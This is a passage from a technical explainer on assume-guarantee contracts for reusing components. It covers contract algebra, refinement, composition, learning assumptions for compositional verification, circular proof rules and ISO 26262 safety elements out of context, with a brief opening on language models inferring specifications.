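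The old context still influenced some of the proposals. The researchers examined ten methods closely and found that when the prompt included values from recorded runs, the model sometimes fixed on those values. When it included the method's existing callers, the model sometimes described how those callers happened to use it. An integrator who wants to move the component may do better to leave such examples out of the prompt, or to compare the answers with and without them.

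Whether the prompt asks for assumptions also matters. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, gave three models the documentation of 164 small Python functions. When they asked only for conditions on the output, 75.8% to 82.0% of the resulting specifications allowed invalid inputs, depending on the model. When they asked for preconditions too, this fell to between 10.4% and 12.4%. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, found that models generally formalize preconditions better than postconditions. Both studies gave the models descriptions in ordinary language, so the results mostly show how well the models translate assumptions that somebody had written down or hinted at.

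Complete specifications are harder for language models to write. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could write specifications that accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.05% of 164 small problems, and the worst on 1.22%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the specifications in this test deliberately leave out memory layout and run-time errors, so even those with a perfect score would not cover many of the assumptions that cause trouble in reuse.

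Models also add undocumented assumptions when they write code. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, collected 180 programs that models had written from vague requests and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions in each, such as what to return when there is no answer. Wu then had models look for these assumptions. Their best score was 0.816, where 1 means finding every assumption and reporting no false ones. It fell to 0.66 when a model's description had to identify the same design decision as the reference answer.

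In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods. They gave a model a component's interface, tests and recorded values, but not its code, and a separate program checked the model's proposed contract against the code. This succeeded on 11 of 22 tasks. Nine of the 11 failures occurred because the checker did not support the notation the model had used. The researchers caution that passing the checks does not show that a contract describes unobserved behaviour precisely.

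A small bank-account program that adds each deposit to a balance and updates a checksum illustrates the method. The recorded deposits were 5, 3 and 7, but the resulting contract requires every deposit to be small enough that neither the balance nor the checksum exceeds the largest integer Java can store. The Ariane unit's specification was missing this kind of limit. None of the recorded runs came near the limit, but it could be recovered from the type of the variables, which is part of the interface. The speed at which a sensor stops being accurate can't be recovered this way, because it doesn't follow from any variable's type.

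## Writing an assumption and a guarantee as a contract

An engineer who has found an assumption still has to write it down in a form that other people or a program can check. "Accurate in good visibility" is too open to interpretation. In the theory that Benveniste and colleagues survey, a contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of behaviours. An engineer can then compare contracts by checking which sets contain which others.

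### Sets of behaviours

A behaviour describes one possible run of a system. It gives a value, or a history of values over time, to every variable the engineers have decided to track. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, recommends including only the detail that the question at hand requires. If nobody cares about an amplifier's timing, a behaviour of the amplifier is just a pair of voltages, one in and one out. For the van's distance sensor, three numbers will do for now: the visibility, the vehicle's speed and the error in the measured distance. The sensor's contract is then:

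- **A:** visibility is at least 50 m and speed is at most 20 m/s.
- **G:** the error is at most 0.5 m.

A contains every combination that meets the first condition, whatever the error, and G contains every combination that meets the second, whatever the visibility and speed. Components and environments are also sets, each containing the behaviours it allows. An environment is valid for the contract if all its behaviours are in A. A component M implements the contract if each of its behaviours is in G or outside A. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, write this as M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every behaviour of M that is in A is also in G.

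| Visibility | Speed | Error | In A? | In G? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 18 m/s | 0.3 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 60 m | 18 m/s | 0.7 m | yes | no | no |
| 60 m | 35 m/s | 0.3 m | no | yes | yes |
| 60 m | 35 m/s | 0.7 m | no | no | yes |

A sensor that can produce the second row even once in a million readings does not implement the contract, which is one reason engineers have also developed probabilistic contracts.

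### The saturated form

The contract allows all behaviours in G and all behaviours outside A. For the sensor, this means that the error is at most 0.5 m, or visibility is below 50 m, or speed is above 20 m/s. Replacing G with this larger set gives the saturated form of the contract. The valid environments stay the same because A has not changed. The implementations stay the same because a component already had to keep each of its behaviours in G or outside A. Two contracts with the same saturated form therefore accept the same components and environments, however differently they are worded. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) uses the proof-checking program Coq to prove that saturation does not change a contract's environments or implementations.

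Suppose a supplier words the guarantee as "the error is at most 0.5 m and the speed is at most 20 m/s". The speed limit adds nothing to the guarantee because it is already in A, so the saturated form is the same as before. Incer Romeo recommends omitting from the guarantee anything the assumption already covers. The shorter version is logically equivalent and shows the reader what the component is responsible for. The saturated form is convenient for proofs and tools but awkward to read.

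### Refinement

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Formally, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A contains all of A′, and the saturated guarantee of (A, G) lies within that of (A′, G′). Kastenbaum and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to two more intuitive conditions: every valid environment for (A′, G′) is valid for (A, G), and every component that implements (A, G) implements (A′, G′).

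These conditions let an integrator replace a part without repeating the whole analysis. The argument that the van is safe relies on the van being a valid environment for the sensor and on the sensor's error staying within 0.5 m. Both remain true if the new sensor implements a refinement of the old contract. For the same reason, a manufacturer can give each supplier a contract and let the suppliers work independently. Each supplier may design to any refinement of its contract, provided the manufacturer has checked that the contracts fit together.

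Suppose a new sensor assumes visibility of at least 30 m and speed of at most 20 m/s. It guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m when visibility is 50 m or more, and at most 0.8 m when it is lower. The new contract is a valid refinement of the old one, even though its guarantee allows behaviours that the old guarantee excludes, such as an error of 0.8 m at a visibility of 40 m. A visibility of 40 m is outside the old assumption, so the old contract allowed any error there. Comparing the saturated guarantees takes this into account.

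A new braking controller can have a stronger guarantee than the old one and still fail the test because it also assumes more. Suppose the original needs brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s², while the replacement guarantees that the vehicle stops with 2 m to spare but needs at least 7 m/s². A van whose brakes deliver 6.5 m/s² is a valid environment for the first contract but not for the second, so the second contract doesn't guarantee even that the van will stop. The new controller might still work well in the van, but the integrator would need new evidence to claim that.

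Software can check refinement if engineers write the contracts in a suitable formal language. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, use temporal logic, which describes how values change over time. They tried their tool, OCRA, on an aircraft wheel-braking system that other researchers had described with contracts, and found missing details in how those contracts refined one another. In principle, such checks can always reach an answer when a system changes in discrete steps, but they sometimes can't when time is continuous, so tools then rely on methods that may end without an answer.

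### Contracts that nobody can fulfil

A contract is consistent if some component can implement it, and compatible if some environment can satisfy its assumption. Checking only that the sets aren't empty misses some bad contracts.

Suppose someone puts the speed limit in the sensor's guarantee instead of its assumption. The contract now assumes visibility of at least 50 m and guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m and a speed of at most 20 m/s. Many behaviours satisfy this contract, but the sensor cannot enforce it because it does not control the van's speed. In their 2007 report, Benveniste and colleagues distinguish the values a component controls from those its environment controls, and require a component to accept any values from its environment. They call a contract consistent only if its saturated guarantee permits the component some response to every history of the values it does not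 control. This contract is inconsistent because no sensor reading can make the guarantee true when the van travels at 35 m/s in clear weather.

Compatibility is the corresponding requirement on the assumption, which must not restrict what the component itself controls. If the sensor's contract assumed that the sensor's own error never exceeds 2 m, no vehicle could ensure that the assumption held.

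Cimatti and Tonetta's framework does not cover whether a component can accept all valid inputs, so designers who use it have to check this separately. Westman and Nyberg (2018) point out a related problem. If a component and its environment share no behaviours, their combination has none, and an empty set of behaviours satisfies every guarantee. A proof that the guarantee holds is therefore useful only if designers also show that the component and its environment can run together.

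### How much to assume

A stronger assumption makes a component easier to build but harder to use. If the assumption already implies the whole guarantee, as Incer Romeo observes, there is nothing left to implement. If the contract assumes nothing, the sensor's makers have to meet the 0.5 m guarantee in every fog and at every speed. A supplier usually has reason to prefer a strong assumption, because it reduces work and liability. An integrator would rather have a weak one, but a weak assumption that covers conditions the supplier has not tested is of little value. If the makers tested the sensor only up to 20 m/s, writing "at most 40 m/s" in the contract does not make it accurate at motorway speeds.

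Some conditions have to hold whenever anyone uses the component, while others matter only for a particular promise. Werner Damm, who co-wrote the survey, and his colleagues call the first kind strong assumptions and the second kind weak assumptions. Suppose the sensor burns out above 16 V. A supply voltage of at most 16 V is then a strong assumption, since no sensible design exceeds that limit. Visibility of at least 50 m is a weak assumption, because a van may drive through fog as long as nobody relies on the 0.5 m figure while it does. An engineer can therefore put the voltage limit in A and write visibility into G as a condition: if visibility is at least 50 m, the error is at most 0.5 m.

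### When the assumption is false

A contract requires nothing of a component when the assumption A does not hold. A sensor can implement its contract and still report random numbers at 35 m/s if A excludes that speed. If the Ariane navigation unit had come with a contract that assumed the horizontal velocities of Ariane 4, the unit would not have breached it by sending diagnostic data to the main computer on Ariane 5. Engineers who want a component to fail gracefully have to add a guarantee of that behavior with a weaker assumption. For example, the sensor's makers could promise a warning signal whenever visibility or speed is out of range, but only if the sensor can measure both.

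The 2007 report gives a small example. A control unit should switch an output on exactly when two inputs, a and b, are both on, and a monitoring unit checks the result. The dangerous event is the output being on while a is off. The first contract assumes that the control unit is working and guarantees the correct output. The second assumes only that the monitoring unit is working and guarantees that the dangerous event does not occur. If the control unit fails, the system may stop doing its job, but it must still prevent the dangerous event as long as the monitoring unit is working.

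Researchers disagree about what a false assumption means for the design as a whole. According to Cimatti and Tonetta, some treat a contract as the statement "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". A false assumption then makes the statement vacuously true, so nobody has broken the contract. Cimatti and Tonetta instead follow Meyer in treating a contract as two separate requirements, one on the environment and one on the component, so the design is wrong if the environment does not meet its requirement.

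In their wheel-braking example, the contract assumes that two redundant signals for the brake pedal's position always agree and that there is never more than one fault. It guarantees that the brakes respond within 10 time units. Under the first reading, a disagreement between the signals only means that the braking system no longer has to meet this guarantee. Under the second, whoever designs the rest of the aircraft has to show that the signals always agree.

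The two readings also differ on refinement. The sensor's contract could be rewritten to assume nothing and guarantee "if visibility is at least 50 m and speed is at most 20 m/s, the error is at most 0.5 m". Exactly the same components implement both versions, so anyone who judges contracts only by their implementations will treat them as interchangeable. But every vehicle is a valid environment for the rewritten contract, while the original allows only slow ones in clear weather. Cimatti and Tonetta object that a theory which ignores environments lets a supplier "refine" a contract by strengthening its assumption. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had earlier laid much of the groundwork for composing such specifications. Incer Romeo notes that they wrote specifications as implications but still insisted that refinement weaken the assumptions, which the logic of implication alone did not require.

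The two-requirement reading seems safer for someone reusing components, because anyone who compares the motorway car's top speed with the sensor's limit will see the problem. With bare implications, the problem emerges only if someone tries and fails to prove that the car stops in time. The two-requirement reading can also wrongly reject a vehicle, such as a van that sometimes stands parked in fog with its sensor switched on. Treating visibility as a weak assumption avoids this, but then the integrator has to remember that meeting A no longer guarantees an accurate distance.

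### Function, timing and resources

A component often has several contracts, because different teams are responsible for what it computes, how fast it responds and how much power or memory it uses. The aircraft contract above covers only timing. Its formula requires brake line pressure to change within 10 time units of a change in pedal position, but doesn't specify the direction of the pressure change. A system that released the brakes when the pilot pressed the pedal could satisfy it, so a separate contract has to cover function.

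A component with two contracts must honour each one whenever that contract's assumption holds. The conjunction of the two expresses this as a single contract. Its assumption is that at least one of the original assumptions holds, and its guarantee is that both saturated guarantees hold. For the control and monitoring units, the combined assumption is that the two are never faulty at the same time. An environment that meets only the timing assumption is valid for the conjunction, but the component then guarantees only timing. An integrator who needs readings that are both accurate and on time has to establish both assumptions.

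Incer Romeo shows that engineers can analyse one aspect of a system at a time and reach conclusions that hold for the whole system. But some requirements depend on two aspects together. Suppose the sensor is accurate to 0.5 m and its timing contract allows a reading to be up to 20 milliseconds old when it reaches the controller. At 20 m/s the van travels 0.4 m in that time, so the distance to a stationary obstacle can be wrong by 0.9 m in total, just inside the controller's limit of 1 m. At 35 m/s the car travels 0.7 m, so the error can reach 1.2 m and exceed the limit, even though the team responsible for accuracy and the team responsible for timing could each find nothing wrong.

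Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of behaviours because they compare one run with another. For example, a common security requirement is that secret data must not affect what an outsider can observe. A single run is not enough to check this, because it depends on what the outsider would have seen if the secret had been different. Incer Romeo's thesis extends the theory to such requirements using hypercontracts.

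### Variables nobody listed

The theory takes the list of variables as given. In Incer Romeo's words, contracts "begin to exist after modeling decisions about components have been effected". If the engineers didn't think of temperature, no set in the contract can exclude extreme cold. Worse, a contract that leaves out a variable formally covers every value of it, because the standard way to combine descriptions with different variables is to extend each one to allow any value of the variables it leaves out. The sensor's contract therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m at −40 °C and with mud on the lens, although the sensor's makers never meant to promise either.

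descyphy's *Assume-Guarantee (A/G) Contracts*, the documentation for one contract tool, defines a contract as a triple (V, A, G), where V is the set of variables, A the assumption and G the guarantee. Listing the variables separately lets reviewers question each one, but they still have to notice any that are missing.

The move to the motorway exposed such a gap in the controller's contract. Its variables include neither the speed v nor r, the distance at which the obstacle first comes into range. Read literally, the contract guarantees that a van travelling at 20 m/s will stop for an obstacle that appears 10 m ahead, which no controller can achieve with brakes that deliver 6 m/s². Adding both variables makes it easy to write the missing assumption, that r is at least v²/12 plus a margin for measurement error and delay. A consistency check on the original contract could not have produced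 this condition, because the contract contained neither variable.

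## Checking that contracts fit together

An integrator who has a contract for each component can combine them into a single contract for the whole system. This composition shows which assumptions the components satisfy for one another and which the integrator still has to justify.

### Composing two contracts

Suppose the contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) are in saturated form, so each guarantee already includes every behaviour outside its assumption. Their composition is the contract (A, G) with:

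- G = G1 ∩ G2
- A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2), where ¬ stands for everything outside a set.

If both components satisfy their contracts, all their joint behaviours lie in both G1 and G2, so the combined guarantee is G1 ∩ G2. The combined assumption includes ¬(G1 ∩ G2) as well as A1 ∩ A2, because A1 ∩ A2 alone would make the environment responsible for conditions that the components already create for each other. The added behaviours are those in which at least one component breaks its contract. They never occur while the components work, so the environment doesn't have to prevent them.

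In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) derive the composition of two contracts as the strongest contract that meets three requirements. The two components together must implement the composed contract. In any valid environment for the whole, the first component must give the second a valid environment, and the second must do the same for the first.

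*Contract Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), states the requirements on environments in terms of sets. The assumption A is the largest set for which A ∩ G2 ⊆ A1 and A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2. This formalises discharging an assumption: if the environment behaves as assumed and one component keeps its guarantee, the other component's assumption holds. A behaviour outside G1 or G2 always meets both conditions, because in saturated contracts anything outside G1 is in A1 and anything outside G2 is in A2. A behaviour inside both guarantees meets them only if it is in A1 ∩ A2. A therefore contains every behaviour that is in A1 ∩ A2 or outside at least one of the guarantees.

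If the van's sensor is the first component and its braking controller is the second, A1 ∩ A2 contains four conditions: visibility of at least 50 m, a speed of at most 20 m/s, an error of at most 1 m and a deceleration of at least 6 m/s².

Any behaviour with good visibility, low speed and strong brakes is in A, whatever the error. If the error is at most 1 m, all four conditions hold and the behaviour is in A1 ∩ A2. If the error is larger, the sensor has violated its guarantee of at most 0.5 m, so the behaviour is in ¬(G1 ∩ G2). The pair therefore assumes only the three conditions on visibility, speed and brakes.

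One possible behaviour of the motorway car has visibility of 60 m, a speed of 35 m/s, an error of 1.5 m and brakes that deliver 7 m/s². The sensor's contract allows this because 35 m/s is outside A1, where it permits any error. The behaviour is therefore in G1 but not in A2, so the test A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2 fails if the integrator includes motorway speeds in A. A checking tool could report this behaviour as a counterexample.

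Suppose the makers then test the sensor at higher speeds and guarantee an error of at most 0.8 m at speeds up to 40 m/s. The check now passes, even though the car still cannot stop within 50 m. The controller's contract leaves out the distance at which the obstacle appears, so the composed contract for the whole car leaves it out too.

An integrator can also work backwards from a contract for the whole to the contract of a missing component, called the quotient. For a target (A, G) and an existing component with contract (A′, G′), Incer and colleagues give the missing component the assumption A ∩ G′ and the guarantee (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′). If the target is a car that stops in time from up to 35 m/s and the existing component is the controller, the quotient requires a sensor with an error of at most 1 m at those speeds, given the same visibility and brakes. The 2015 slides still listed contracts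 of this type as having no quotient.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the composition formula for any number of components, and the integrator can group them in any order. But when each component has separate contracts for, say, accuracy and timing, it matters whether the integrator combines those contracts before composing the components. According to the slides, doing so gives a result at least as strong as composing the accuracy contracts and timing contracts separately. Teams that work separately on accuracy and timing may therefore reject environments that a joint analysis would accept.

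### Proving a property from one assumption

Composition relates contracts to each other, but someone must still show that the actual components satisfy them. For software, this often means model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Large systems usually have too many states to store, so researchers have tried to check one component at a time.

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest proof rule has two premises and a conclusion:

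1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩

Here M1 ∥ M2 means the two components running together, and "true" is an assumption that every environment satisfies. M2 makes A hold wherever it runs, so M1 runs in a system that satisfies A, and P follows. The rule saves effort if A is much simpler than M2, because the check of M1 uses A in place of M2. Cobleigh and colleagues found this rule the most useful in practice for showing that a system never does something bad.

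The difficulty is choosing an A that is strong enough to ensure M1 satisfies P in every environment A allows, but weak enough for M2 to satisfy. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) reported that success in their own attempts at large verification problems depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions of the components, and that the method offered no instant solutions.

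For a given M1 and P, the best choice is the weakest assumption, which an environment satisfies exactly when M1 has property P in that environment. A stronger assumption would rule out some environments where M1 has P, and a weaker one would allow some where it does not. The weakest assumption does not depend on M2, so an integrator can reuse it in every system that contains M1 and needs P.

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, showed how to compute the assumption a component needs its environment to satisfy, when the component is modelled as a finite set of states and events. In one example, a component and its environment share a variable, and the component uses a lock to prevent both from accessing the variable at once. If the component ever accesses the variable without taking the lock, no environment can rule out a clash,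 and the tool reports that the property fails in every environment. If the component always takes the lock, the tool returns the assumption that the environment always takes it too.

To find this assumption, the tool first marks as bad the states that lead to a violation. It also marks any state from which the component could reach a violation through its own internal steps, since no environment could stop it there. The assumption allows every sequence of environment events that avoids the bad states. Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggest that engineers could run the assumption as a monitor alongside the finished system, to give a warning or trigger a special response when the real environment does not satisfy it.

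### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Computing the weakest assumption in one go can exhaust the computer's memory and leave the engineer with nothing. Cobleigh and colleagues instead build up an assumption gradually with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin devised for learning an automaton, a diagram of states connected by events, from yes-or-no answers. The process works as follows:

1. L* generates short sequences of the events through which M1 and M2 interact. For each one, a model checker determines whether M1 could violate P if its environment performed that sequence, and L* records the answer in a table.
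2. L* treats sequences that the table cannot tell apart as leading to the same state. Once the table is complete enough, L* builds the smallest automaton that agrees with it. This is the candidate assumption A.
3. The model checker tests ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. If the test fails, A allows something harmful. L* uses the counterexample to extend the table, then builds a new candidate.
4. If that test succeeds, the model checker tests ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩. If this succeeds too, the proof rule applies and the system has property P.
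5. If M2 fails the test, it can perform a sequence that A forbids. The model checker tries this sequence on M1. If M1 then violates P, the system has a real fault. If not, A was stricter than necessary, and L* uses the sequence to correct the table and build another candidate.

The worked example is a channel made of two components. Input accepts an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the item, outputs it and acknowledges it. The required property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The first candidate assumption lets Output acknowledge at any time but never lets it output anything. This fails at step 3, because Input could accept an item, send it, receive an acknowledgement and accept another item before the first had come out. The second candidate forbids an acknowledgement straight after a send. Under this assumption Input has the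 required property, and Output satisfies the assumption, so the proof is complete.

The researchers then replaced Output with a version that can receive several sends before outputting. The second candidate assumption forbids the sequence send, send, output, which the new component can perform. But Input never sends twice in a row, so the sequence cannot occur when the two are combined. Two more candidates led to the weakest assumption, and the proof succeeded.

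The process always ends, because each candidate has more states than the last and none can have more than the weakest assumption. It often ends before reaching the weakest assumption, as soon as a candidate is good enough for the M2 at hand. Stopping early is efficient for proving one system correct but less helpful for reuse. M1 still has property P wherever the assumption holds, but the assumption may rule out a new environment in which M1 would work. An integrator who expects to move M1 may therefore prefer to continue to the weakest assumption. Cobleigh and colleagues describe how to do this without M2, by replacing step 4 with tests designed to expose any error in the candidate.

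### When each component relies on the other

In the basic rule, M1 relies on M2 and M2 relies on nothing, but real components often rely on each other. Suppose the van's controller also keeps the speed below 20 m/s, but can do this only if the distance readings are accurate. The sensor in turn relies on the low speed to be accurate, so the argument that both work is circular. Whether it is sound depends on what the components guarantee.

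Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, explain the difference with two small processes. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they do keep both variables at 0, and an induction over time proves it without looking at the code:

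- At the start, both variables are 0.
- If both have been 0 up to some step, neither process's assumption has failed yet, so each process must keep its own variable at 0 for the next step too.
- Therefore neither variable ever changes.

If something went wrong, one process would have to break its guarantee first, or both would have to break theirs at the same moment. Either way, a process would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. The same reasoning works for the van, provided it starts slowly with accurate readings and an error in one component can affect the other only a moment later.

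For this argument, defining a contract as "if the assumption always holds, the guarantee always holds" is too weak. Abadi and Lamport point out that a component can break its guarantee first and still satisfy such a contract if the environment breaks the assumption later. They therefore require the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption.

The composition formula shows why the extra step matters. It treats each contract as a plain implication about whole behaviours, so if c and d both leave 0, both assumptions are false and both saturated guarantees hold. The formula therefore gives the pair the assumption that at least one variable always stays at 0. Nothing outside the pair can ensure this, because the two processes control both variables. With the stricter reading of the contracts, the induction makes this assumption unnecessary.

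Now suppose the first process guarantees that c will eventually equal 1 if d eventually does, and the second guarantees that d will eventually equal 1 if c eventually does. The same copying processes satisfy these contracts, but c and d stay at 0 forever. The induction fails because a failure to ever reach 1 doesn't occur at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". The same problem could arise with a sensor that sends its first reading once the controller signals that it is ready, and a controller that signals that it is ready once it has received a reading. Each could wait for the other forever without violating its contract.

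A safety property is a promise that a component can break only at a definite moment, and a liveness property is a promise that something will eventually happen. Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property and makes the problem easier to see. Suppose the sensor promises a reading within 5 seconds if the controller reports ready within 5 seconds, and the controller promises to report ready within 5 seconds if the sensor gives a reading within 5 seconds. If each waits for the other, both deadlines pass at the same moment. Neither guarantee has lasted a step longer than its assumption, as the stricter reading requires, so under that reading both components have broken their contracts. To meet them, at least one component has to act without waiting for the other.

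Circular reasoning can also work for some progress properties if the engineers' definitions of components and contracts meet a further condition, which Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010) give in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress*. Roughly, suppose a component keeps its guarantee in the assumed environment, and the real environment keeps the assumption when connected to anything that behaves as guaranteed. The component must then keep its guarantee in the real environment. Where this condition holds, the engineer can check a whole set of contracts by showing that the guarantees together fulfil the system's contract, and that each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and the system's own assumption. The researchers used this method to verify safety and progress for a resource-sharing protocol in tree-shaped networks.

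A failed proof doesn't always mean that the components are incompatible. A proof rule is sound if it never proves a false claim and complete if it can prove every true one. Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that rules of this circular kind cannot be both. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* gives quite simple examples of true claims that several established rules cannot prove, most of them liveness claims. An engineer whose proof fails may need a different rule or a more detailed contract rather than a different component.

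### How much work splitting saves

Researchers developed these rules partly to reduce the time and memory that verification needs, but the evidence that they do so is mixed. Cobleigh and colleagues tried their learning method on a design model of the software that carries out plans on K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. They checked a requirement about the order in which two components read and clear a shared variable, and found that the design violated it. Splitting the problem saved memory, which can determine whether a large check finishes at all. The largest single check explored 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the two components together. But the learning method took 8.6 seconds, while checking the components together took 0.5, because the method had to test a series of candidate assumptions.

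Two evaluations from 2008, both co-authored by Cobleigh, reached different conclusions. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) improved the method by starting with only some of the events in the interface and adding others as needed. In several case studies, it scaled significantly better than checking the whole system. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) found that splitting allowed larger systems to be verified in only a few cases, and that those systems were only a few sizes larger. This second result is probably the better guide to what an arbitrary system will gain, because the study was designed to evaluate the approach rather than present a new method. The difference may also depend on where the boundary falls. If two components interact through a few simple events, a small assumption can stand in for one of them, but if they share a lot of detail, the assumption may be almost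 as complex as the component it replaces.

A more recent result suggests that splitting a system into components can help when proving the whole system safe at once is infeasible. To prove that a system is safe, engineers often look for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every possible step and implies the safety property. These invariants become complicated because they must remain true after every step of the entire system. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give each component a contract and find a local invariant that only has to remain true after that component's steps. Their method ensures that the local invariants together form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

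They illustrate this with two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Each database reports when it is prepared, and a coordinator then tells them all to commit or abort. In a simplified version of the protocol, a proof that the databases never disagree about the outcome needs to assume only that the coordinator never sends both commands for one transaction and never sends "commit" until all the databases are prepared. The proof can ignore how the coordinator keeps its records.

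Dardik and Kang also applied the method to a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses. They say that no existing automatic technique could find an inductive invariant for it, but their method found one semi-automatically, with people doing part of the work. They report that the contracts and local invariants also gave insights into the protocol that a single global invariant did not. These insights may matter more to an integrator than the saving in computing time.

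Other researchers have worked on computing the composed contract. This is hard when contracts describe behaviour over time, because the result should refer only to what is visible from outside, so a tool has to eliminate the internal variables that connect the components. Existing tools for such contracts, including OCRA, check a decomposition that the designer supplies. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives a way to compute the composed contract and the quotient for a restricted but common format, in which each assumption or guarantee consists of starting conditions, conditions that always hold and conditions that keep recurring.

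Their method gives up some precision to keep the results in this format. Composition may produce an assumption stricter than necessary or a guarantee weaker than possible. In 16,000 randomized checks, they found no unsound result. Excluding trivial cases, the method gave the exact answer for 35.3% of the problems that produce assumptions and 78.6% of those that produce guarantees. A tool like this may therefore reject a context in which the system would work, but it should not approve one that the contracts don't support.

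Which method is faster depends on the problem. Narter and colleagues compared their method with exact elimination using the program Spot. Spot took 0.003 seconds with one recurring condition, 62 seconds with five, and more than 300 seconds with six. The new method took between 0.05 and 0.36 seconds with one to eight conditions. But when there were seven internal variables to eliminate, the new method took 137 seconds and Spot took 7.8. Components that share many variables are therefore slow to compose, which is another reason to keep interfaces narrow.

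Their case study is an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. When the supervisor detects no hazard, it may command any speed between a tenth and a fifth of the distance to the obstacle, so at 18 m it may command as little as 1.8 m/s. The vehicle's contract assumes a command of at least 2 m/s whenever the vehicle is in "moving" mode. The tool combined these contracts and derived a condition that appears in neither, which is that the obstacle must be at least 20 m away whenever there is no hazard signal. Computing the composed contract and a quotient for the supervisor took about a second.

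The supervisor also assumes that hazard signals stop once the obstacle is more than 15 m away. Together, these conditions mean that no obstacle may be between 15 and 20 m from the vehicle. An integrator could hardly guarantee that in real traffic, and would have to change one of the contracts, for example by having the supervisor command at least 2 m/s in that range. Read separately, both contracts would have looked reasonable. The tool could find the conflict because the contracts already contained the distance and the commanded speed.

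## Developing a safety part before its use is known

An integrator combining contracts needs one for every component, but a supplier often has to write a component's contract before knowing where the component will be used. A chip maker may sell the same microcontroller for steering, brakes and airbags, including for vehicles not yet designed. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, provides a procedure for such cases. Under the standard, a part that a supplier develops for an assumed use, instead of for a specific vehicle system, is a Safety Element out of Context (SEooC).

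### Starting without a vehicle

ISO 26262 adapts an older general standard, IEC 61508. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the older standard suits one-off or low-volume systems such as an industrial plant, where engineers install the system and then validate its safety on site. Carmakers, however, must validate a design before mass production starts. They also share the work with suppliers. IEC 61508 does not specifically address this arrangement, so ISO 26262 adds requirements for how customers and suppliers divide the work.

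The standard's normal procedure begins with the vehicle. Engineers list the hazards and set a safety goal for each serious one. They give each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), based on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could control the outcome. In ISO's example, the hazard is an airbag inflating when it shouldn't, and the safety goal is that it inflates only in a crash that requires it. To achieve this, engineers might first decide to detect a crash in two separate ways, then choose two accelerometers that face different directions and two independent firing circuits. The airbag inflates only if both circuits close.

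A company that sells accelerometers to many customers enters this process near the end. It doesn't know which safety goal its part will serve, or whether the system will have a second accelerometer. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* reports that many component makers were highly critical of the standard in its early days, but most have since adapted. They have a strong commercial reason to do so. Texas Instruments (2023) says that developing its processors as SEooCs lets them support many applications and safety goals.

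Clause 9 of ISO 26262 Part 10 gives guidance on SEooCs, with examples for a whole system, a hardware component and a software component. Part 10 only explains the rest of the standard, which takes precedence if the two conflict. ISO 26262 is not a law, but *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics industry association, points out that most carmakers' contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance.

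### From assumptions to a safety manual

The supplier's part of the procedure works as follows:

1. The supplier assumes what kind of vehicle system the part will belong to and which hazards the part could contribute to.
2. It assumes safety goals for that system, along with safety mechanisms outside the part that will help to meet them.
3. From these it derives safety requirements for the part itself, each with an ASIL.
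4. It develops the part to those requirements and tests it under the assumed conditions.
5. It writes a safety manual, which lists the requirements the part meets, the conditions the customer has to provide and the work the customer has to do.

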